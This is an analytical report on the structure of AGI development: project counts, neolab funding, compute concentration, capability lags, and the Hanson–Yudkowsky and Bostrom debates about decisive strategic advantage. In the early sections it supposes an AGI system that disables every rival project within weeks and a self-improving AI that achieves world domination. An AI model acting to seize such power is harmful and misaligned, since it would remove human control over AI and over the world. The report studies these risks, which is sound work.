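# Few Leading Labs or Many Small Projects: The Structure of AGI Development and the Risk of a Sudden Decisive Milestone

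## Why would the number of AGI projects matter?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, across domains. There is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sets a demanding one in *Foom & Doom 1*. The system must write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human intervention. Groups of very different sizes are trying to build AGI. The leading labs are the developers whose best models are at or near the highest measured capability. In late 2026, these are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Followers have less capable models but use broadly the same methods. Small projects aim at AGI with a small fraction of a leading lab's staff and computing power, some using the same methods and some using quite different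 ones.

The number of AGI projects matters for two risks. AGI might come first from a group that governments and rival developers were not watching, or whoever builds it might gain an advantage that no rival can counter. More projects probably make an unexpected winner more likely, but they may also shrink the winner's advantage, since the runner-up in a crowded race tends to finish close behind. The number of projects alone doesn't determine either risk. A hundred projects that all wait for the same published method amount to far fewer than a hundred independent attempts, and a race between two developers can still be close. Here, a developer's lead means the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, which is the gap that matters.

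### What it takes to build a large language model

The leading labs all work with large language models, which are neural networks: mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers split an enormous body of text into words and pieces of words, then have the network predict each piece from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Over trillions of pieces, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then train the model further by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for succeeding at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming.

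Training a language model takes computing power, data and algorithms, and a newcomer can run short of any of them. Computing power is the most visible. By a common rule of thumb, the first stage of training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each piece of text. For 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces, that comes to 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years, and ten thousand such chips would need seventeen days. Some data is harder to get than the rest. Anyone can collect public web pages, but problems written by experts cost money, and a developer needs customers to get records of how people use its model. Algorithms include the design of the network and the method for training it. Researchers publish some of this work and keep the rest within their companies. A follower with plenty of chips may lack only the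 unpublished methods, but a small project without that many chips needs methods efficient enough to make up for the shortage.

### Three events that people run together

A "sudden" arrival of AGI can mean an unexpected group building it first, a large jump in capability, or a lead that becomes decisive.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump, or discontinuity, in the usual way, by extending the past trend and counting how many years of earlier progress the new advance equals. In 2007, for example, the ratings of chess programs rose in one step by a little over five years' worth. Such jumps are rare across technologies. The word "jump" can also mean either a leap from mostly inconsequential systems to AGI or an explosion of progress that starts from AGI, and people use "hard takeoff"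 for both. The researcher Ben Garfinkel tried to remove this ambiguity with the term "sudden emergence", which, as the wiki article *Sudden emergence* explains, refers only to the leap to AGI.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition if it chose to. Because the advantage is relative to everyone else's capabilities, what counts as decisive changes over time. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today.

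The three events don't have to happen together. Suppose, for example, that capability has been rising by 10 points a year, that AGI requires 105 points, and that the best-known lab is at 100.

- A little-known group has quietly kept pace and stands at 101. It crosses 105 a month or so before the famous lab does. The winner surprises everyone, yet nobody has jumped above the trend and the lead is short.
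- The famous lab finds a new method and goes from 100 to 150 in a single release, five years of progress at once. Its rivals work out the method and match it within two months, before the lab has done anything irreversible with it. There was a huge jump, by the group everyone expected, and no decisive advantage.
- The famous lab crosses 105 on schedule, three months ahead of the next developer. Its system needs only a few weeks to disable every rival project. Here the lead is decisive, although neither the winner nor the pace was a surprise.

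People dispute whether the last case could happen. AI Impacts says a decisive advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, which would mean that an ordinary lead of a few months is never enough. Whether that is right depends on how much an AI could do in a few months, which people already disagreed about in 2008.

### The 2008 debate

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very fast.

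Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to help teams improve their own tools. In 1968 Engelbart's group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that better tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He thought the same would hold for AI, so progress would spread through an economy of developers who buy, sell and copy one another's work.

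Engelbart's failed project is weak evidence on its own, and Yudkowsky thought it a poor guide to AI because its tools left the engineers' brains unchanged. An AI that could redesign itself, he argued, would improve its own ability to make further improvements. He saw only two comparable events, the emergence of the first self-replicating molecule and of the human mind, and in each case a single lineage took over. Hanson instead compared AI with farming and industry, where the pioneers gained something but their neighbours copied them. He estimated that about half of farming's spread came from the first farmers taking territory and half from locals adopting the practice.

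Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and he estimated Yudkowsky's figure at over 10 percent. When the two debated again live in 2011, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe his scenario, in which a small team combines published work with some new insights of its own and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson said in that debate that somebody should be working on the possibility, even though he thought it unlikely.

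Near the end of their 2008 exchange, Hanson concluded that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about locality, meaning whether improvements stay inside the project that makes them. Yudkowsky had argued that they would, because the AI programs of the day had such different designs that one couldn't use what another had learned, and researchers mostly started from scratch. He thought trading improvements between two AIs would be even harder than trading facts, but acknowledged that his forecast would change if these conditions changed drastically. Hanson replied that every new technology begins with many different styles and then settles on standards, after which people who start from scratch rarely beat those who share.

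Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about this partly because they had different views of what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, meaning a small number of deep design insights, and in 2011 he guessed that about ten remained to be found. Hanson thought it was mostly content, meaning the many particular things a mind knows. To test Yudkowsky's view, Hanson supposed that each of twenty insights doubled a system's effectiveness. The total gain would be 2²⁰, or about a million, which he judged nowhere near enough for one small project to outgrow the world. But Yudkowsky did not think the insights alone had to produce all of that growth, because he expected the AI to keep improving itself once it passed a critical point. Hanson's calculation leaves out this self-improvement, so it tests only half of Yudkowsky's argument.

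Events since then have mostly supported Hanson's view on sharing. Leading labs and followers build on the same basic design, and anyone can download open-weight models, whose developers have released the trained parameters. The condition on which Yudkowsky rested his argument for locality has changed drastically. The evidence on the nature of minds is less clear. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture, and he admired Cyc, a store of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Language models owe far more to the approach he dismissed, although he was right that an AI would have to inherit a great deal of human knowledge. Sharing among today's developers also doesn't show that a future design would spread in the same way, and Byrnes revived the small-team view in 2025 for that reason.

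Another of Yudkowsky's arguments still holds after the change, because it does not require the leader to be far ahead. He imagined states racing to run emulations of human researchers on extremely fast computers, with the winner only one day in front. If the emulations think ten thousand times faster than people, an hour gives them about a year of work, which they can spend making themselves faster still. He did not believe this would happen, but used it to show that races become less stable as the competitors' output feeds back into their own research. In the same essay he described the opposite case, in which twenty-five countries develop machines that copy themselves. The machines first make a quarter of their own parts, then half, then nine tenths, and no country suddenly gains a military advantage along the way. Both races are close, but a competitor can do much more with a short head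 start in the first.

### Bostrom's version of the question

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the terms now used to discuss this issue in *Superintelligence* (2014). In one chapter, he asks how large the successful project will be and whether the front-runner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. His answer to the second question depends on how the gap between the leading projects compares with the time a machine takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins, but if it takes decades, many projects will be going through it at the same time. If it takes months, either could happen.

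The definition is very hard to meet, as readers of the book noticed when they looked for a historical case. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the chapter led by Katja Grace (2014), one participant proposed the American monopoly on the atomic bomb just after 1945. Another objected that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. Grace thought American domination plausible but added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world. A small group inside the Manhattan Project could hardly have achieved the same domination.

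In a discussion of small AI projects, one estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about ten thousand times more productive to outcompete everyone else. A participant called this too strict, since a project could steal resources or concentrate on defeating armies without outproducing the whole economy. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a ten-thousandfold gain would still leave the team with only a modest share of world output, and that a firm with valuable assets was more likely to have them confiscated by governments than to succeed in a campaign of theft. He thought a company could realistically succeed if AI research capacity suddenly became the most valuable resource on Earth, in which case its share of the world's resources might rise from 0.01 percent to 90 percent. Without such a rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

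Christiano's condition is much narrower than the idea as many people use it. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* observes that much thinking about AI policy assumes that an actor with a sufficiently better AI could disarm all opponents.

### What the evidence has to answer

Early in their debate, Hanson listed the factors that make the best competitor pull away from the rest. After an argument over wording, Yudkowsky accepted every item, so the two agreed on what to look for, though they expected to find different things. Hanson's list and Bostrom's comparison of times raise four questions, and the answer to each affects how much the next one matters.

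Hanson wrote that with more competitors, the best one's lead over the second best shrinks, though its lead over the average grows. This effect depends on the projects being independent, since projects that share a method tend to succeed or get stuck together.

Hanson's list includes leaks of information, which narrow the gap between competitors. Copying can also shorten the lead that a jump creates. Suppose two developers start level and one jumps ahead by *J* years of progress at the old rate. The other can catch up by its own efforts in *J* years, or by copying in some time *C*, so the lead lasts for roughly the shorter of *J* and *C*. If rivals can copy a five-year jump in four months, the lead lasts about four months.

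How much a leader can gain depends on the size of single steps. Hanson noted that results vary more when quality depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones. If AI progress consists of small steps, *J* is small and even perfect secrecy gains the leader little, but if one insight can be worth many years, the leader's gain depends almost entirely on *C*.

The value of a lead also depends on how quickly its holder can use it. Yudkowsky added to the list the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. A four-month lead may be ample for an AI that can multiply its own research speed in a week, but it is worth very little to one that must first wait two years for new factories.

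## How many AGI projects are there, and how are effort and methods divided among them?

The fullest lists of AGI projects come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank that tried in 2017 and again in 2020 to find every group working on AGI. Investors have since funded many new companies, and venture-capital firms have done much of the counting. Estimates for 2026 range from a few dozen projects to well over a hundred. A handful of developers hold most of the money and computing power, and many of the other projects depend on the same few companies for chips, staff or models.

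### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 AGI projects in 30 countries. Most belonged to universities or companies, most published their code, and almost all worked in the United States or a country allied with it. Baum counted as AGI any AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. This is a looser test than being able to do most of the intellectual work people can do, because a program can reason across many domains and still be weak. The 2020 survey kept this definition, which also includes many cognitive architectures (computer models of how a mind fits together) and attempts to reproduce a brain in software.

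Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched more widely for the update, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They reviewed three years of the field's journal and conference proceedings, ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. For the first time, they also searched Crunchbase (a database of start-up companies) and GitHub (where programmers publish code). They found 72 active projects in 37 countries.

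The number of AGI projects barely grew between 2017 and 2020, although the surveys' original counts rose by more than half, from 45 to 72. The wider search in 2020 found at least 25 projects that Baum had missed, which raised the 2017 count to 70, in 36 countries. Of those 70, 57 were still active in 2020 and 13 had stopped, while 15 new projects had started.

About half of the 72 projects were private companies, and about half published their code. Almost half were based in the United States and five in China, while 20 were multinational, including six that operated in both the United States and China. The researchers could identify military connections for nine projects, mostly through basic research, and they found no large government project.

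Fitzgerald and colleagues call their count of 72 projects a lower bound. They used only published information, so they would have missed a secret project that could become an unexpected winner. They also searched mainly in English and collected most of their information between June and September 2020. But the count overstates the amount of AGI work by giving a group of a few people the same weight as DeepMind, though the researchers did exclude the many projects that announced an interest in AGI but showed no other sign of working on it.

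Counting projects by their stated aims also leaves out important groups. The survey excluded some AI teams at large technology companies as narrow AI projects. Google Brain is not among the 72 projects, although its researchers had helped write the 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use.

The largest projects had over 100 times the full-time staff of the smallest. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Six years later, OpenAI and DeepMind's owner, Google, are leading labs, while the two Lausanne projects are not. Both Lausanne projects set out to simulate brains, partly for neuroscience, and despite their large staffs, that method has yet to produce a capable general system. Size still had some predictive value, since two of the four largest projects went on to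 lead and none of the other 68 did. However, staff numbers may partly reflect earlier success, because backers hire more people where results already look good.

Anthropic, the third leading lab, did not yet exist in 2020. Its founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other researchers, were then at OpenAI and left to start it in 2021, according to Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab*. A complete list of AGI projects in 2020 would therefore have included only two of today's three leaders, both near the top.

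### Counting the neolabs

Many founders have since followed Anthropic's example by starting neolabs, which are research-first AI companies founded since about 2023, often by former staff of leading labs, and usually funded before they have anything to sell. Two venture-capital firms have counted them. Leonis Capital found 119, which had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, while Radical Ventures found a little over 40, with about $40 billion in funding. Sina Tech published the Leonis report in Chinese translation as *当估值变成招聘工具* ("When valuation becomes a recruiting tool", 2026).

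The two totals differ so much largely because there is no agreed definition of a neolab. Leonis sorted its 119 companies by how much it costs to test their central idea and how fast a success would earn money. Sixty have expensive tests and slow earnings, including superintelligence labs without a product, makers of humanoid robots, and companies searching for drugs and materials. Another 24 have expensive tests and quick earnings, including developers of large language models and autonomous weapons. The remaining 35 work on cheaper problems such as small models, generated media and safety research. Many of the 119 are therefore not trying to build AGI.

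Figures from Radical Ventures give a rough idea of how many neolabs are pursuing general intelligence. Those labs had raised $15 billion, three eighths of the neolab total. Three eighths of Leonis's 119 companies would be about 45. That is probably too many, because labs that aim at general intelligence tend to raise unusually large sums, so their share of the money is larger than their share of the companies. A few dozen well-funded newcomers is a fair guess. These are in addition to whatever remains of the 72, most of which would not appear on any investor's list.

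Both firms have an interest in presenting this category of company favorably, and Radical has invested in several of the companies it describes, including World Labs, Decart and Inherent. Their totals count money that was actually invested, but funding is poor evidence of technical progress here. Only 16 of Leonis's 119 companies disclosed any revenue. Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before releasing a product. In late 2025 it reportedly sought a valuation of $50 billion but did not complete the round. Leonis concluded that investors were largely bidding for people. It estimated that probably only a few thousand researchers in the world could credibly lead a training run near the frontier.

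A small AGI project in 2026 can be well funded by the standards of a few years ago. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT, according to Radical Ventures, while eight neolabs in North America and Europe have each raised at least $1 billion in a single round since the start of 2025. They are small only compared with the frontier labs, whose cumulative funding Radical puts at nearly $400 billion, or about $27 for every dollar that has gone to neolabs pursuing general intelligence.

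### What the newcomers are trying

Some neolabs want to replace text prediction as the central task in training. A world model instead learns by predicting the next state of an environment. If it sees a glass slide towards the edge of a table, for example, it should predict that the glass will fall and break. The training data can be video, sensor readings or the results of a robot's movements. The best-known company working this way is AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta and which has raised more than $1 billion. Its backers expect models that learn from text alone to stop improving at some point. The approach partly overlaps with that of the leading labs, because world models are still large neural networks and the leading labs also train on images and video.

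Other companies keep more of the usual recipe and change one part of it. Radical Ventures groups them by approach:

- Continual learning, at Core Automation and Adaption Labs. Today's models stop changing when training ends. These companies want a model whose parameters go on changing with experience, without losing what it learned before.
- Reinforcement learning in simulators, at Ineffable Intelligence and Reflection AI. An agent acts, the simulator checks whether the move won the game or the molecule bound to its target, and the agent learns from the result. The founders think this can lead to discoveries that no human text contains.
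- Diffusion, at Inception Labs. Most language models write one piece of text at a time, and each piece has to wait for the one before. A diffusion model drafts a whole block and refines it in several passes, which can make it much faster.
- Energy-based models, at Logical Intelligence and Flapping Airplanes. The system scores complete candidate answers against a set of constraints and searches for the one that fits best, which should help where an answer must be verifiably right.
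- Recursive self-improvement, at Recursive and Inherent. Models propose changes to their own design, and each generation builds on the last.

These six approaches amount to fewer than six separate theories of how AGI might arrive, because some differ little from what the leading labs do. Leading labs already use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, and diffusion mainly offers speed. Energy-based models and world models depart further, since their proponents reject next-word prediction as the route to general intelligence.

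Safe Superintelligence is harder to classify because outsiders can't tell whether it has a new method or a different version of the old one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced it in June 2024 to build a single product, a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion within four months, and less than a year later investors valued it at $32 billion, though it had no public roadmap. Of the neolabs, it comes closest to the quiet project that Hanson asked his readers to imagine in 2008. Even so, its existence, founder and funding are all public, so observers know to watch it even if they don't know what to look for.

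Discovery Loop wants to automate research itself. Jeff Dean, long one of Google's most senior engineers, founded it in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) describes how its AI agents run experiments, study the results and use them to improve the company's models and plan further research. The company reported more than 5,000 such cycles, but that count doesn't measure how much each cycle improved anything. It has a team of 43 people and has raised about $28 million per person, so it is small in headcount more than in budget. It is starting with machine learning, chip design, materials and drugs, where a computer can do much of the testing.

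*Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin founded Noeri in 2026. Its software studies how a company carries out a task, then changes the instructions, the tools, the choice of model for each step and sometimes the models themselves. A person approves each change. The software can use other developers' closed or open-weight models. Noeri calls this self-improving AI, but much of the improvement is in how customers use models that others have trained.

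A few older projects still work outside the language-model paradigm. OpenCog was on the 2020 list, and its successor, OpenCog Hyperon, stores facts, rules and programs in one large network of linked items. Several methods, including logical inference, evolutionary search and neural networks, read and rewrite this network, so each can immediately use the others' results. The design draws little from the leading labs' work, and the project has far less computing power than they do.

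### Has AI research narrowed?

Most researchers don't work at companies founded on unusual ideas, though these companies make the field look varied. Several groups have tried to measure the variety of AI research from its papers, and on the whole they find that the research has become less varied.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) measured the variety of topics in AI preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. Variety increased at first, as people tried deep learning in many settings, then stagnated and perhaps began to fall. The finding remained the same under different ways of identifying AI papers and sorting them into topics. The study also suggested that smaller academic institutions may be helping to maintain variety, and speculated that collaborations with companies pull the research of more prominent institutions towards the dominant methods.

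The decline appears to have continued. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from five disciplines, published between 2015 and 2025. It compared pairs of papers by their word frequencies, and separately by the frequencies of their scientific terms, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. The average distance hardly changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell at an almost constant rate, slightly more slowly since 2021. The researchers concluded from the most common terms that computer science was converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI.

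Part of that fall may come from the way people write. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard phrases about licences and author contributions from the biomedical papers, much of the apparent loss of variety disappeared. They did not apply the same filter to computer science, where the share of papers following a common seven-section template rose from 1 percent to 19 percent over the period. The study also covers all of computer science, not just AI. Still, it shows that the convergence began long before ChatGPT.

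*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) sorted 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences by topic. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing the phrase "language model". In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19 percent of accepted papers, up from under 4 percent in 2022. The share of papers that use language models is higher, because some don't have such a keyword.

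The conferences also grew, from 8,733 papers in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025. Excluding language-model papers, the count nearly doubled, from roughly 8,400 to 16,100, even as this other work's share of the field shrank. For the risk of an unexpected winner, the absolute amount of this work matters more than its share, because a team's chance of finding the right idea doesn't fall when a thousand others take up language models. The team may, however, find it harder to get chips, money and attention.

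Khanbayov and Kurban also found that topics can rise abruptly. Diffusion models were close to absent before 2021 and reached 2,101 papers in 2025, while reinforcement learning grew steadily. They used data from before 2022 to set criteria for spotting such surges early, then tested the criteria on the surges of 2023 to 2025. The criteria flagged 63 percent of those surges, but only 27 percent of the flagged topics went on to surge, which is twice the rate for topics picked at random. A marginal method could therefore become a major one with little reliable warning. World models are among the topics currently flagged.

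All of these studies count publications, so they cannot show whether a leading lab is exploring ten unpublished methods or has put most of its staff on a single one.

### Who holds the computing power?

Computing power is easier to compare than ideas, and much more unevenly spread. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each of the largest American developers uses in total for research, training and serving customers. It bases its estimates on disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and its own analysis of data centres, and expresses them as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The figures below, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), are for December 2025. The last column gives each lab's share of the five-lab total, calculated from the central estimates.

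| Developer | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how each company divides its chips between its AI lab and the rest of its business. The table also omits Chinese developers, some of whose models compete with the best while using far fewer chips.

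Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five labs together use probably less than half of the world's AI chips. Much of the rest runs other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social networks, or serves smaller developers. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. A company that owns so many chips could become a stronger competitor in AGI by reassigning some of them, which makes it a more plausible source of sudden new competition than a start-up that must first find a supplier.

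The leaders' share is growing. OpenAI's computing power rose about seventeenfold in two years, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. An illustration from Epoch shows how quickly a modest difference in growth adds up. Two labs start with 20 percent of the world's computing power between them. If they quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples, they hold about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Epoch does not forecast this, since the labs might run short of money or new chips first.

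Developers rarely disclose what a frontier training run costs, but the same estimates allow a rough calculation. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025. Its capacity grew over the year from about 390,000 H100 equivalents to 1.74 million, which at a steady rate of growth means an average of about 900,000. A year has 8,760 hours, so OpenAI paid roughly $2 per chip-hour. At that price a run that occupies 100,000 chips for 100 days costs

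100,000 × 2,400 hours × $2 = $480 million.

The final training run is the smaller part of the expense. According to Epoch, most of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research. In 2025, research and development used about $8 billion of computing power, roughly half of the company's computing capacity. Repeating the whole programme would cost closer to $8 billion than to $480 million, though a follower who already knows which experiments failed can skip many of them.

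Leading labs keep spending more on computing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than half of what all 119 companies on Leonis's list together raised in almost three years. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use data centres belonging to xAI, now part of SpaceX. That is as much as all the money Radical Ventures counted for neolabs pursuing general intelligence.

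Even a well-supplied neolab has an order of magnitude less computing capacity than the leading labs. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that Reflection AI has between 0.08 and 0.12 gigawatts under contract. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so Reflection has about a twentieth as much, or roughly 90,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch estimates that a million H100 equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. One such run would then need a few tens of thousands of chips, which Reflection has. A neolab with this much compute can therefore train at the scale that led the field in 2023, which may be enough to test a new method, but it cannot train at the scale the leaders use now.

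### An index of concentration

Economists have a standard way to combine the number of firms and their sizes in one figure. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squares of the market shares, in percent:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A single firm with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000. If *n* firms have equal shares, each has 100/*n* percent, and the index is 10,000/*n*. An index of *H* therefore means the market is as concentrated as one with 10,000/*H* equal firms.

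Suppose three firms have 30 percent each and ten have 1 percent each. The index is 3 × 900 + 10 × 1 = 2,710, which corresponds to about 3.7 equal firms, although there are 13. Squaring the shares gives the small firms almost no weight. If each of the ten split into ten equal firms, there would be 103 in all, but the index would fall only to 2,701.

Epoch's central estimates for the five American labs give an index of about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 equal firms. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Google's computing power is uncertain, but even if its lab had 2.5 million H100 equivalents, the top of Epoch's range, the equivalent number of firms would only drop from 4.5 to 4.1. Adding ten neolabs, each with a twentieth of OpenAI's computing power, which is generous for most of them, would lower the index to about 1,720, or 5.8 equal firms,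 an increase of only about 1.3.

This supports the picture of a few large labs, provided that a project's share of computing power is a fair guide to its chance of success. It probably is among developers who use the same method and compete mainly on scale, but it isn't for a project that hopes to need far less computing power. OpenCog Hyperon adds practically nothing to the index, and this would still be true the day before a breakthrough, so the index doesn't measure an outsider's chance of success.

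### Projects that share staff, chips and models

Project counts and concentration indexes share a weakness because both treat each project as separate. Suppose a hundred projects each have a 1 percent chance of reaching AGI in some period. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Suppose instead that they all need the same missing discovery, which has a 5 percent chance of being made, and that each project would then have an independent 20 percent chance of using it to reach AGI. Each project's overall chance is still 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 5 percent, because they all fail without the discovery. If the discovery is made, about twenty projects would be expected to succeed.

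The real projects lie somewhere between these cases. Fitzgerald and colleagues found in 2020 that many of the 72 shared personnel or parent organisations, or worked together. The neolabs have stronger ties. Radical Ventures counted more than 40 neolab founders from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. In Leonis's data, American founders often came from Google, OpenAI and Meta, while founders in China had more academic backgrounds. People who learned the field in the same few places tend to share assumptions about what is worth trying, and they take knowledge with them when they leave. A founder who left because a former employer wouldn't pursue an idea may still use familiar methods for everything else.

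Projects also use the same chips, many of them made by Nvidia. According to Sina Tech's account of Leonis's list of 119 neolabs, Nvidia had invested in 34 of them, more than any venture-capital firm had. These investments also bring Nvidia customers, since computing typically takes well over half of a neolab's spending. If Nvidia's chips ran short, or if Nvidia chose to supply some customers first, dozens of projects would be affected at once.

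Few AGI projects own the data centres they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main suppliers of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google as those of Anthropic. The two labs' suppliers have since begun to overlap, as OpenAI has signed contracts with Google and Amazon, and Anthropic with CoreWeave. Some suppliers are also competitors. Google competes with both labs and supplies both, while SpaceX, which also competes with both, rents capacity to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI. When OpenAI and Anthropic bought more capacity in 2026, their expansion raised the price of a chip-hour by about 30 percent across the industry, which made research more expensive for every smaller project.

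These arrangements reduce the chance that a large training run will come as a surprise. When a project rents tens of thousands of chips, the supplier, often a rival, knows roughly how many it uses and for how long. The contracts can also become public, as Reflection's $150 million-a-month deal with SpaceX did. To train at this scale in secret, a group would have to own its data centre or find a supplier willing to keep quiet.

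Sharing a base model ties projects together most closely. A company such as Noeri can make other developers' models more useful, but if it relies on a closed model, the owner can raise the price or withdraw access. Open-weight models remove that risk because nobody can take back files that users have downloaded. However, all projects built on the same open-weight model still start with its abilities and faults.

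## How far behind the leading labs are the others?

A developer with a twentieth of OpenAI's chips could be two months or two years behind OpenAI, so researchers estimate the gap by testing released models and converting the differences in score into time. By these estimates, the leading labs overtake one another every few weeks or months. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are about three months behind the leading labs on general tests and six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. The estimates leave out unreleased models.

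### From points to months

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. The quickest way to turn a gap on this index into time is to divide it by the speed at which the best score has been rising:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had found in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. At that rate, the 5-point gap equals a little over four months of progress.

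That figure depends on how fast scores rise. The highest score in Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models in the spring of 2026 was 159, for GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April. The best score then rose by 15 points in 200 days, or about 27 points a year, and at that rate 5 points takes a little over two months. Epoch also revises its scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, but by November its score was 169. At 14 points a year, that revision equals two and a half months of progress.

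The ranking of the models is more certain than their scores. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from 156 to 167, which is wider than any gap discussed here, but much of that uncertainty must be common to all the models. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99 percent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, though the two are only about three points apart. Fable 5.2's five-point advantage is therefore unlikely to be noise.

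Another way to measure the lag, without division, is to find when a leading model first reached the follower's score. The two methods can disagree. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind. The best closed model that day was 6.1 points ahead, which gives about the same lag by division. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.7 points. The lag by division jumped to more than six and a half months, while the lag by date had grown by three days.

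Both methods measure a past lag, which equals the leader's current lead only if the follower goes on to repeat the leader's progress at the same pace.

### What a release date measures

Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed it and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index. OpenAI can't have made four months of progress in eight days, so it must have had a model close to Fable's level before Fable came out. The four-month gap was between Anthropic's newest model and the last one OpenAI had chosen to release, which makes it a poor measure of the gap between the two companies.

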